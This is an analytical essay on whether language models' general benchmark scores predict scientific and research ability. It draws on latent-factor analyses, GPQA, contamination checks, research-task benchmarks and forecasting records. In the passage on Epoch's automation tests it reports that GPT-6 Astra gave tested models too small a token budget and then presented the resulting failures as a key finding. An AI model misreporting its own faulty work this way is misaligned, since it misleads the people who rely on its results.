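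Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, studied 19 models with scores on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, GPQA Diamond and a programming test. Release date accounted for 72 percent of the variance in GPQA scores and 47 percent in GSM8K scores. When Krakauer removed the straight-line trend over release date from each test's scores, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent. In the invented example, the same step would cut it from 98 to 50 percent, the lowest possible value for two tests. So a good part of the general component remains among real models of the same age.

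How closely science scores track general scores depends on the general test. After correction for date, GPQA scores had a correlation of 0.86 with MATH (competition-style problems) but only 0.47 with GSM8K (school word problems). With only 19 models, the true value of the second correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.8. Still, a model that is unusually good at hard mathematics for its age is probably also good at expert science questions.

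The general component may also be getting weaker. On four of the tests, excluding GPQA, it explained 92 percent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent over the following six months, and 64 percent after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Krakauer attributes the decline to specialization. But these figures come from eight, seven and four models, and four is too few for a meaningful significance test. Newer models also score near the top of MMLU and GSM8K, which leaves little real difference between them to measure.

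### Separating ability from scale

Correcting for date does not remove the effect of scale, because developers often release small and large models on the same day. Kearns tried to separate scale from ability with a latent-factor model, a method that psychologists use for intelligence and personality tests. In its basic form, for one ability:

score = loading × ability + error

The ability is "latent" because nobody can measure it directly, so the method estimates it from tests whose scores rise and fall together. The loading is how strongly a test depends on that ability. The error covers anything specific to one test, such as confusing instructions or wrong answers in the key. For example, the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of about 40 percent, and Epoch AI now rescales scores on it. Principal component analysis has no error term,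 so flaws in a test can end up in the components as if they were part of a model's ability.

Psychologists can stop there, but for language models there is also a known cause of better scores. Kearns therefore added a second equation:

ability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

The remainder is what makes a model better or worse than expected for its size. Kearns also allowed for the S-shaped relationship between ability and score, and for the points a model gets by guessing.

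The data came from a public leaderboard with scores for 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles on topics such as logic, dates and sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that the number of parameters could predict. Model size therefore explains some of the tendency for scores to rise together, but leaves much of it unexplained.

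Kearns goes further and concludes that the general factor in earlier studies was mostly a proxy for scale. In the basic latent-factor model, one dominant factor explained 72 percent of the variance that the tasks shared. In the full model, which includes both the S-shaped curve and size, the three largest factors explained 41, 36 and 14 percent. Almost all of this change came from the curve, because the three largest factors explained 41, 37 and 14 percent when Kearns fitted a version with the curve but without size.

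The number of parameters is also a poor predictor by itself, much worse than a model's scores on other tasks. Kearns predicted the best models' scores on each task from the results of weaker models. The average squared error was 3.56 with size alone, 1.47 with principal components and 1.16 with the full latent-factor model. The last two methods use scores on other tasks, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

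But parameters are only one part of scale. The smallest of the original Llama 3 models is only slightly larger than the smallest Llama 2 model, but Meta trained it on far more text. In this analysis, any improvement from the extra text counts as ability, so the correlation of 0.48 could still be partly an effect of scale. The tasks are also mostly short puzzles, which makes the thesis more useful for its method than as evidence about science. Nobody has yet published an analysis that separates ability from scale in this way for a large set of science tests.

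### Why the scores rise together

Even if a general component survives every correction, it could have two explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it gets better results on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. The invented example of the language and planning teams is an extreme version of the contingent case.

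A table of scores looks much the same whether or not the scores reflect one underlying ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index summarizes scores well by putting models on one scale of general capability, but it doesn't test whether that ability exists. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, assumed a single scale mainly for simplicity.

Epoch AI did find weak evidence for the contingent case in its second component, which it nicknamed "Claudiness". Models that score high on it, such as Anthropic's Claude models, tend to do well on agent tasks and less well on vision and advanced mathematics. This pattern fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents and suggests that work on one ability does not automatically improve the others. However, the component was only borderline significant. Krajewski and colleagues found stronger evidence in an experiment where models trained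 only on web pages scored no better than chance on mathematics and code.

The reason the scores rise together hardly matters for predicting exam results. Someone who knows a new model's scores in mathematics and general knowledge can estimate its GPQA score well, as long as developers keep training models in roughly the same way. The reason does matter for the transfer assumption, which concerns what happens to science when a developer adds computation and ordinary web text. Scientific scores would also rise in the deep case, but in the contingent case they would rise only if the developer also paid for scientific data and training.

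Assuming the pattern extends to research is even riskier, because nearly all of these tests have answers that somebody already knows. Epoch AI suggests finding a test of something unusual whose answers aren't in the training data, and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. Unsolved research problems would be good candidates, because no model can have read the solutions.

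## GPT-4-era models on science exams and expert questions

Barnett and Besiroglu published their forecast in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4. At the time, most of the evidence about whether very large models could do science came from exams. GPT-4 did much better on these than its predecessor, and OpenAI had predicted parts of its performance in advance.

### What OpenAI forecast

OpenAI made its prediction of GPT-4's loss shortly after training began, without using any results from the run itself. It also tried to predict a test score. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and the pass rate is how often a model's program works. OpenAI fitted this formula to smaller models:

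−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α / C^k

C is training computation, and α and k are fitted constants. Krajewski and colleagues later used a formula of the same form for their twelve benchmarks. The smaller models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training ended. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

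Both forecasts worked, but both were about computer code. The forecast for coding problems covered only those that every smaller model could solve at least once in many attempts. OpenAI published no forecast for a science exam, so its exam results show how much scores rose from one model to the next but not whether the rise was predictable.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

The table compares the two models on three tests of general language, the 57-subject MMLU exam and three science tests. The language tests are HellaSwag, which is about everyday events, WinoGrande, which is about what pronouns refer to, and DROP, which combines reading comprehension with arithmetic. The last two columns are calculated from OpenAI's scores.

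| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Share of missing marks gained | Odds of a mark multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 85.5% | 95.3% | 68% | 3.4 |
| WinoGrande | 81.6% | 87.5% | 32% | 1.6 |
| DROP | 64.1% | 80.9% | 47% | 2.4 |
| MMLU | 70.0% | 86.4% | 55% | 2.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 85.2% | 96.3% | 75% | 4.5 |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 29% | 58% | 41% | 3.4 |
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 40% | 60% | 33% | 2.3 |

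Whether science scores improved as much as general language scores depends on how we measure the gain. The olympiad scores rose by 29 and 20 percentage points, more than any score on a general test. But GPT-3.5 had already done well on the general tests, so those scores had less room to rise. As a share of the marks that GPT-3.5 had missed, the olympiad gains were smaller than most of the others. The change in the odds of a correct answer is probably the fairest measure, because on a logistic curve equal steps in ability multiply the odds by the same factor. By that measure, general language and science improved by similar amounts, and gains varied more within each group than between them.

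The school exams have some clearer exceptions, mostly in essay writing and some mathematics rather than the natural sciences. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both got 2 out of 5 on the AP exams in English language and English literature, and both got 4 out of 6 for writing on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. In competition mathematics, GPT-4 doubled GPT-3.5's score on AMC 12, a contest for high-school students, but did slightly worse than GPT-3.5 on the easier AMC 10. On the other AP exams, scores rose from 2 with GPT-3.5 to 4 with GPT-4 in chemistry, from 3 to 4 in physics, from 4 to 5 in biology and from 1 to 4 in calculus.

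GPT-4's gain in science can't all be credited to pretraining. Reinforcement learning from human feedback barely changed its average score on multiple-choice exams, but some individual scores changed a lot. After this training, GPT-4's score rose from 58 to 72 percent in AP chemistry, from 62 to 71 percent in AP physics and from 52 to 63 percent on the chemistry olympiad, while it fell in calculus and environmental science. On the three exams where it rose, the base model answered 94 of 165 questions correctly and the finished model 113. Some of this improvement is surely chance, since these three results were picked from 28. Still, the base model may have been weaker in chemistry and physics than the headline scores suggest.

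### University problems and molecules

Multiple-choice exams leave room for guessing. *SciBench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) instead uses 869 problems from ten university textbooks in physics, chemistry and mathematics. Most answers are numbers, and the model had to come within 5 percent of the right one. GPT-3.5 solved 9.6 percent of the problems and GPT-4 solved 33.8 percent when given only the question. GPT-4 did best, at 43.2 percent, when it saw a few worked examples and could use Python for calculations. Even then, its results ranged from 68 percent on a probability textbook to 23 percent on a classical dynamics textbook.

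One problem is to compare how much energy a hot object gives off at two wavelengths. GPT-4 wrote the right formula but got the arithmetic wrong. When Wang and colleagues had it use Python, it put one wavelength in the wrong part of the formula.

Two students examined 112 incorrect solutions by GPT-3.5 to find more general causes of its errors. Wang and colleagues grouped these causes into ten missing skills, including calculation, causal reasoning, spatial perception and recognizing the necessary assumptions. They then had another copy of GPT-3.5 assign each error to one missing skill, and human checkers rejected about 20 percent of its labels.

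Asking GPT-3.5 to work step by step cut the share of errors due to calculation from 29.0 to 13.6 percent. Accuracy rose only from 9.6 to 12.2 percent, so most problems where the arithmetic was fixed probably still failed for another reason. The share of errors that the classifier attributed to faulty causal reasoning rose from 18.3 to 32.2 percent. Giving each error a single label is crude, and none of this was measured on GPT-4. Still, the results suggest that a calculator alone would not have made GPT-3.5 good at university physics.

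*SciEval*, by Sun, Han and colleagues, is a much larger test, with about 18,000 questions. On its fixed part, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 84 to 76 percent in biology, 69 to 64 percent in chemistry and 65 to 52 percent in physics. Chemistry scores improved the least of the three, although they had improved the most on the AP exams. The comparison may slightly favor GPT-4, because Sun and colleagues used it to write the wrong options for many of the questions.

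They also generated 2,000 chemistry questions from PubChem, a public database of molecules. A model might have to give a compound's molecular weight or write its structure as a string of symbols. GPT-4 got the exact answer 11 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 8 percent. The questions depend on details of individual molecules that often can't be worked out from general knowledge of chemistry.

On a smaller set of questions about twelve university laboratory experiments, human graders gave GPT-4 an average score of 93. It did well on the principles and design of the experiments, but Sun and colleagues found even the best models unsatisfactory at analyzing the results.

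In 2023, Microsoft researchers tested GPT-4 more informally. They had specialists try it on tasks from drug discovery, biology, computational chemistry and materials design, mostly by judging individual answers, and considered it promising. Case studies like these can show that a model is able to give a useful answer, but not how often it does so, which a comparison with a scaling law would require.

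### GPQA

GPQA became the standard test of expert knowledge in science. David Rein and colleagues released it in November 2023, with 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry written by specialists. The team validated the questions by testing them on two groups, and Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark* summarizes the results. Experts with doctorates in the relevant field got 65 percent right, or 74 percent after discounting mistakes they later recognized. Skilled people from outside the field got only 34 percent, even with more than half an hour per question and unrestricted use of the web.

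GPT-4 scored 39 percent, against an expert baseline of 70 percent, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025). Each question has four options, so guessing alone gives 25 percent. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, we can estimate the share it knows:

share known = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

This gives about 19 percent for GPT-4, 60 percent for the experts and 12 percent for the educated outsiders with web access. On MMLU, the same calculation gives GPT-4 about 82 percent. The gap between GPT-4 and the experts was therefore larger than it appears from the raw scores, though GPT-4 already scored higher than the outsiders.

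Researchers mostly report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions chosen for difficulty and quality. LabIndex gives the experts' accuracy on it as 81 percent. GPT-4 scored well below this and the other expert baselines, so the choice of baseline matters less for it than for later models.

A single score cannot distinguish between the two interpretations of the 39 percent that were available in 2023. Someone who believed in the transfer assumption could have read it as an early point on an S-shaped curve, and a skeptic as a sign that general knowledge does not carry over to expert problems.

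### Had GPT-4 seen the questions?

Exam questions may have appeared in a model's training text, which AI researchers call contamination, and the model may have memorized the answers. OpenAI checked for this by taking three random 50-character pieces of each exam question, ignoring spaces and symbols, and searching for them in the pretraining text. It counted a question as contaminated if any of the three appeared. It then recalculated the score without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

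The check found matches for 1 percent of the AP biology exam, 3 percent of the biology olympiad, 5 percent of the chemistry olympiad, 12 percent of AP physics and 16 percent of AP chemistry. Removing the matched questions made almost no difference to GPT-4's scores. In the multiple-choice part of AP chemistry, 11 of the 60 questions had matches. GPT-4 got 8 of those 11 right and 35 of the other 49, which is nearly the same rate. Even if it had memorized all 11, its score would have been 77 percent instead of 72. On the LSAT, a law-school admissions test, GPT-4 did worse on the questions with matches (64 percent) than on the rest (84 percent).

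So exact copies of exam questions in the training data cannot explain GPT-4's results in science. Reworded copies might explain some of them, and OpenAI acknowledged that its search could miss questions with slightly different wording. It also did not check the much smaller dataset from the later training stage. The training text must also have contained many similar problems with solutions. Learning from those is legitimate, but it makes an exam a poor guide to how the model would do on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

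Newly written questions are a better safeguard against contamination if they are of the same kind as the old ones. Sun and colleagues generated physics questions from formulas, and GPT-4's score dropped from 65 percent on the fixed set to 26 percent on the new one, about what guessing would give. But the new questions were all calculations and the fixed ones were not, so the drop may partly reflect the change in question type. GPT-4's score on the new questions also varied with the prompt, from 18 percent when it had to work step by step to 51 percent when it first saw three examples. We therefore can't tell from the drop how much of the original score came from memory.

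### Questions built from raw data

Nearly all of these tests present the science in words. *Scientists' First Exam* (2025) instead uses images of spectra, diffraction patterns, weather maps, protein structures and other data. Specialists in five fields wrote its 830 questions. GPT-4 had scored 86 percent on MMLU, but its successor GPT-4o scored 27 percent on this exam. The reasoning model o3 did best, with 34 percent.

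The low scores are partly due to a limit on answer length. To keep costs down, the team limited every answer to 1,024 tokens, including any reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from Google, often reached the limit before answering, and it scored 8 percent. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, it scored 46 percent, better than any other model in the study. GPT-4o writes much less before answering, so the limit probably explains little of its result.

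A model can also fail these questions before it reasons at all. The exam tests perception (such as counting the peaks in a spectrum) separately from interpreting the data and comparing several images. GPT-4o scored 36 percent on perception, 26 percent on interpretation and 17 percent on comparison. If a model miscounts the peaks, it will get the answer wrong however much chemistry it knows. The exam is therefore weak evidence about reasoning, but quite good evidence about whether a model that knows the textbooks could work with a laboratory's data.

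*Scientists' First Exam* also compares models of different sizes. Two families of open models improved as they grew. In two stronger families, the largest models were not significantly better than the smaller ones, and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL did worse than the 7-billion-parameter version. The team suspects that the developers made the models larger without adding scientific data in proportion. The study did not test this by varying the training data, but the explanation fits the training experiments in which the choice of text mattered most.

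### The same kinds of test in 2026

The best models now score close to the maximum on GPQA. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 92 percent by December 2025. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was first on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard as of its September 2026 update, with 95.5 percent. By then, Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models.

Small differences between the top scores no longer mean much. According to LabIndex, Epoch AI estimates that about 8 percent of the questions may be invalid, or about 16 of the 198. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed only about 9. If the estimate is right, the model matched the official answer on at least seven invalid questions, whereas guessing on all 16 would match about four. The estimate may be too high, or the model may have learned some of the official answers in training.

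Gemini 3.1 Pro is no longer the newest model, but it has scores on enough of these tests to allow a comparison. *ScienceArena* (2026) uses problems from recent science olympiads, *Classroom Final Exam* (2026) uses multi-step problems from university courses, and *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) uses scientific questions with images.

| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|
| International Physics Olympiad 2025, theory | 98% |
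| GPQA Diamond | 95% |
| International Chemistry Olympiad 2025 | 82% |
| *Classroom Final Exam* | 60% |
| *Science Edge Evaluation* | 45% |

The physics score is slightly higher than the best human contestant's. The chemistry score is far above the gold-medal threshold but below the human winner's. The university problems are the closest current equivalent of SciBench in this list, and the model still failed on two in five of them. It had a limit of 16,000 tokens for its reasoning, which may have lowered its score.

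*Science Edge Evaluation* attributes 36 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors on questions with images to limited visual precision. The share is 19 percent for the newer Gemini 4 Argon, so reading the image seems to account for less of the difficulty than it did. Scores on *Scientists' First Exam* have also risen. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) reports scores on that exam of 48 percent for GPT-5.2 and 59 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. The same two models scored 86 and 89 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

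Language models learned to answer expert questions within two years of GPT-4's 39 percent, which disproves the pessimistic reading of that score. The improvement does not prove that the scaling law for web text applies to science, because the later models also had different training data and, in most cases, reasoning training and more time for each answer. In runs from December 2025, the evaluation page *GPQA* recorded 93 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, which took 70 minutes to answer the 198 questions, and 65 percent for GPT-5.1, which took two minutes. The models come from different companies and differ in more than answering time, but a gap this large between two models released in the same month is hard to attribute to pretraining.

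General scores have also become a less reliable guide to specialized ones. Intern-S1-Pro, a model built for scientific work, scored 87 percent on MMLU-Pro, about the same as GPT-5.2. On a set of tasks about small molecules, it scored 75 percent and GPT-5.2 scored 48. On another set, about the chemistry of biological molecules, the scores were 49 and 12. Its developers chose these tests, and the model may have trained on similar tasks. Such training is also the most likely explanation for the gap, since two models can be equally good at general knowledge and differ widely in chemistry if only one has trained on it. OpenAI also found a gap within a single model, with GPT-5.2 scoring 77 percent on new olympiad-style questions and 25 percent on tasks modeled on research.

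## Research tasks and actual results

GPT-5.2 scored 77 percent on olympiad-style questions but only 25 percent on research tasks, which is a reason to doubt that a model that answers questions well can also do research. Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this link in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* by asking ten models questions that came out of research projects, and then having a few of the models work on whole projects.

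### Questions from research projects

The Scientific Discovery Evaluation has 1,125 questions in 43 "scenarios", which are kinds of work that come up in research projects, such as predicting what a reaction will produce. Panels of specialists in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics each picked about ten scenarios from their own projects. They wrote the questions by hand or generated them from public datasets, and kept a question only if the panel agreed on its answer.

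Scores run from 0 to 1, and a field's score is the average over its scenarios. The "effort" setting controls how long GPT-5 reasons before it answers.

| Field | Questions | Best of the ten models | GPT-5, medium effort | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 200 | 0.71 (Claude Opus 4.1) | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Chemistry | 276 | 0.60 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Materials science | 486 | 0.75 (GPT-5) | 0.74 | 0.75 |
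| Physics | 163 | 0.60 (GPT-5) | 0.58 | 0.60 |

GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA Diamond, well above its score in any of the four fields. Song and colleagues take the difference as a sign that exam performance does not carry over to research. They may be right, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. Some of the new questions require things human experts can't do without tools, such as inferring a metal atom's spin state from only the structure of its compound. A score of 0.60 on questions like that could be worse than a chemist's or much better. The panels also adapted some questions from existing benchmarks, including GPQA, so the two tests aren't fully separate.

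The variation within a single field is more informative. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis, which means working backward from a molecule to the reactions that could make it. It scored 0.23 on working out a molecule's structure from its NMR spectrum (the signals its atoms give off in a strong magnetic field), even though a partly correct structure earns partial credit. GPT-5's average chemistry score would have been a poor predictor of either result. A real project may need both skills, in which case the weaker one would limit its progress.

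The best models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek also tend to do well and badly on the same scenarios. In chemistry and physics, the correlation was above 0.8 for every pair. All four models made the same mistake on 4 of 22 questions about how to make metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous crystals. Taking a majority vote among several models would therefore not help much where they are weakest. Song and colleagues suspect that similar pretraining data is the cause.

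The researchers also collected the two questions in each scenario that the leading models most often got wrong. Those models scored below 0.12 on this set of 86 questions, mostly because of how the researchers chose it. GPT-5 Pro is a fairer test because it wasn't used to select the questions. It reasons for longer than GPT-5 and costs 12 times as much, and it solved nine questions that every other model missed.

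### Did scale stop helping?

Song and colleagues conclude that larger models and longer reasoning bring diminishing returns in scientific discovery. If they are right, this counts against the assumption that scaling laws from internet text carry over to scientific reasoning, so it matters how they reached their conclusion.

Song and colleagues found that scores rose in all four fields from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 mini to the full GPT-5, which is some evidence against a plateau. They argue for a plateau by comparing successive releases. GPT-5 did only slightly better than OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3, and was clearly worse in 8 of the 43 scenarios. The gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5-chat, neither of which reasons at length before answering, was negligible. They infer that pretrained models had more or less converged over the previous 18 months.

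The flat result between GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat doesn't show that scaling laws fail to carry over to scientific reasoning, because OpenAI has published neither the size nor the training computation of either model. If OpenAI pretrained both with about the same computation, any scaling law would predict about the same loss, so a flat result would be expected even if the laws do carry over. If GPT-5-chat had a hundred times more pretraining, the same result would be strong evidence against transfer. Nobody outside OpenAI can say which case is closer to the truth. Model size presumably did change across the three versions of GPT-5, the only such comparison here, and the larger versions scored higher. However, OpenAI may have trained the small versions differently, so size may not be the only cause of the difference.

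The test is also too small to detect modest gains. With 163 questions and a score near 0.60, chance typically moves a result by about 0.04, so a real improvement of that size in physics could easily go unnoticed. In chemistry, the score rose from 0.53 at medium effort to 0.60 at high effort, which is a larger gain than "barely improves" suggests.

A comparison of two DeepSeek models is easier to interpret because they share a base model. R1, which reasons before it answers, beat V3.1 in all four fields and in most scenarios. One scenario asks whether a molecule satisfies Lipinski's rule of five, a checklist of properties such as weight and number of hydrogen-bond donors that suggests whether a drug would work as a pill. V3.1 scored 0.65 on this scenario and R1 scored 1.00. Performance on research questions can therefore change a lot with no change in the base model, and a scaling law based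 only on pretraining would not predict this.

### From questions to projects

In the second half of the study, Song and colleagues set up eight projects as searches. A model proposes candidates, such as molecules or equations, and a computer program scores each one. The best candidates go back to the model, which alters and combines them to make the next batch. The table shows five of the projects beside the models' results on related questions.

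| Project | Related questions | Result of the project |
|---|---|---|
| Find the metal compound whose electrons shift most in an electric field | Weak for every model | Three models found the best of 1.37 million candidates within 100 suggestions |
| Find the equation behind a set of measurements | Strong | Much lower error than PySR, a standard program for the task |
| Design new crystal structures | Strong | Better than many specialized AI models |
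| Plan a full route for making a molecule | Strong | No better than traditional software |
| Find the lowest-energy state of the Ising model, a grid of interacting magnets | Weak for every model | Only R1 beat a simple evolutionary algorithm |

Three of these projects turned out as the question scores would suggest. The other two did not, and they miss in opposite directions.

A hundred random picks would have had about a 1 in 13,700 chance of including the best metal compound. So the models were clearly not choosing at random, although they did poorly on direct questions about the properties of such compounds. The scoring program probably supplied the information they lacked. Because it measured each compound's properties, the models only had to identify which changes helped and make more like them.

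Planning a synthesis route is harder than answering the single-step questions because every step has to be valid. If a model got each step right 85 percent of the time, with independent mistakes, it would get a five-step route right 44 percent of the time and a ten-step route 20 percent. The question scores don't exactly measure reliability per step, but the failures are consistent with errors accumulating over a route, since the models often wrote impossible molecules partway through. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the study, did best on this project, ahead of both GPT-5 and GPT-5-chat.

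Exam-style scores can overstate or understate how well a model will do in a project, and the direction of the error seems to depend on whether the project gives feedback along the way. But all eight projects came with a fixed goal and a program to measure progress toward it. None required the model to decide what was worth finding out, and none involved a laboratory. Song and colleagues also used only one search method and one way of prompting, so a better setup might have changed the ranking. The newest models in the study date from 2025.

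### Research tasks with human standards

OpenAI's benchmark, *FrontierScience* (2026), separates set problems from research tasks. The olympiad part has 100 short-answer questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The research part has 60 open-ended subtasks, which graders mark against a ten-point rubric that covers the steps of a solution as well as the final answer. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning*, 42 olympiad medalists and 45 scientists, ranging from doctoral candidates to professors, wrote the questions.

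The comparison has an advantage over the one between GPQA and the Scientific Discovery Evaluation because one team built both parts for the same three sciences. However, the 77 and 25 percent scores come from different kinds of marking, and an open-ended answer can lose points in more ways than a short one. The 52-point gap is probably too large for marking alone to explain. Even in the research part, the model starts with a well-formed question, which a working scientist often doesn't have.

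Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standard for human employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The first round covered six models and 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

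Hong and colleagues warn that this result doesn't mean the models are 65 percent of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements. For instance, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning one into an experiment that somebody could run. Exams rarely test the judgement needed to set up an experiment and interpret its results. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what those models could do.

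*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a second round in November, in which none of six models met the employee standard. Two of the six, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tie at the top of Epoch's general index of capabilities, but on Epoch's work Fable averaged 82 percent and Astra 65.

Other tests of open-ended research have had similar results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) covers a benchmark of 25 machine-learning problems in which AI agents had 12 hours and powerful chips to devise their own experiments. All five models fell below the target. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026)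 also answers no, based on early results from another Epoch test. All of these tests concern AI research, where an experiment is a computer program, so they don't cover sciences in which an experiment can take a year.

### Proofs and proteins

Over the same autumn, AI produced some of the most important mathematical results in decades. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. By October, AI had solved hundreds of open problems. The newsletter writer Ben Linford reported in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (2026) that in November, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI proof in Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces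 between subatomic particles. The same month, a research system that used an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by the third day, according to Linford's *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (2026).

In mathematics, models that do well on problems with known answers have also found new results. Scores on FrontierMath, whose problems have known answers, had reached 94 percent by September 2026, and models succeeded on open problems at about the same time.

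Mathematics is also the science where this step should be easiest. A computer can check every line of a formal proof. A failed attempt wastes only computation, so a system can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. Developers can also reward a model in training for each proof that passes, which they cannot do for a theory that will take ten years to confirm.

OpenAI had GPT-6.2 design proteins to bind chosen targets, a common starting point for new drugs. Specialized biology models helped generate the sequences and choose candidates, so GPT-6.2 did not produce the result alone. Linford reports in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (2026) that 35 of the 322 proteins made and tested bound their targets, or about 11 percent.

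An 11 percent success rate is very useful when tests are cheap and can be run in parallel. If each design has the same independent chance of binding, a laboratory that tries 20 of them has about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that works. With the same success rate, a company that could afford only one clinical trial would fail 89 percent of the time. Binding is also an early step in developing a drug, and most of what can go wrong comes later.

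One advantage of the protein result as evidence is that it includes the 287 failures. We can't tell from a list of solved mathematical problems how many attempts failed.

These successes come from sciences where someone can state the goal exactly and check a candidate quickly, by computer or in a cheap assay. The metal compounds in the Scientific Discovery Evaluation are another example. Much of science doesn't meet these conditions. An ecologist who counts birds for five seasons cannot run a thousand versions of the study, and a physicist may get one chance to choose what a detector will look for. A proof of a famous conjecture also doesn't test whether a model can pick a good question, because people had already picked it. In biology, everyday use still looks more modest than the headlines suggest. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list literature review, writing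 and coding as common uses of language models among biologists.

### How the forecasters did

Few people expected the mathematical results so soon. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with what he and others had predicted.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
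| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| When AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | Proposed solution to Navier–Stokes in September 2026 |

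Todd had given a 7 percent chance of a result like the last one by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and truly new insights. The transfer assumption is most doubtful at this step from known answers to research, but people who expected it to fail in mathematics forecast poorly.

It is less clear that extrapolating trends worked best. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, which turned out too slow. He had also treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark as tiny, though on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. Forecasters who continued the faster trend would have done better, but those who expected it to steepen sharply were too early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025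 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that actual progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent.

These results are limited evidence about science for two reasons. The forecasts in the table cover only mathematics and tasks done on a computer, so they can't show whether chemistry or biology kept up. And the trend that did well is a trend in test scores during the period when developers added reasoning training. Extending the Hoffmann curve for web text would have given no reason to predict a faster trend after 2024. Todd's results favor extrapolating measured abilities, which is different from extrapolating loss.

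### Work that is hard to check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that can be checked quickly and on open-ended ones. Their own evidence comes from a project in which AI agents do open-ended research and write papers about it. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers.

There is good reason to expect such a gap, because reinforcement learning needs a signal of success. It is easy to check whether a program runs or an equation balances. It is much harder to judge the choice of a new research direction, because success may take years to appear and people may disagree about whether it has. This would explain why the same generation of models could settle famous conjectures and still fall short at planning a project for Epoch.

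A rejected paper does not establish the stronger claim of "growing". Writing a paper takes many steps, and as with long answers, the chance of getting them all right can stay near zero even while each step becomes much more reliable. We can judge the agents' current ability from the reviewers' verdict, but not how fast they are improving.

In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (2026), Todd argues that people confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check. One of his examples is a benchmark of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts and models both rate each argument, and a model's score depends on how closely its ratings match the experts'. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. Another test tries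 to measure research taste by having models design experiments to improve an AI system. A model with better taste needs less computation for the same improvement, and progress on this test sped up around the start of 2026.

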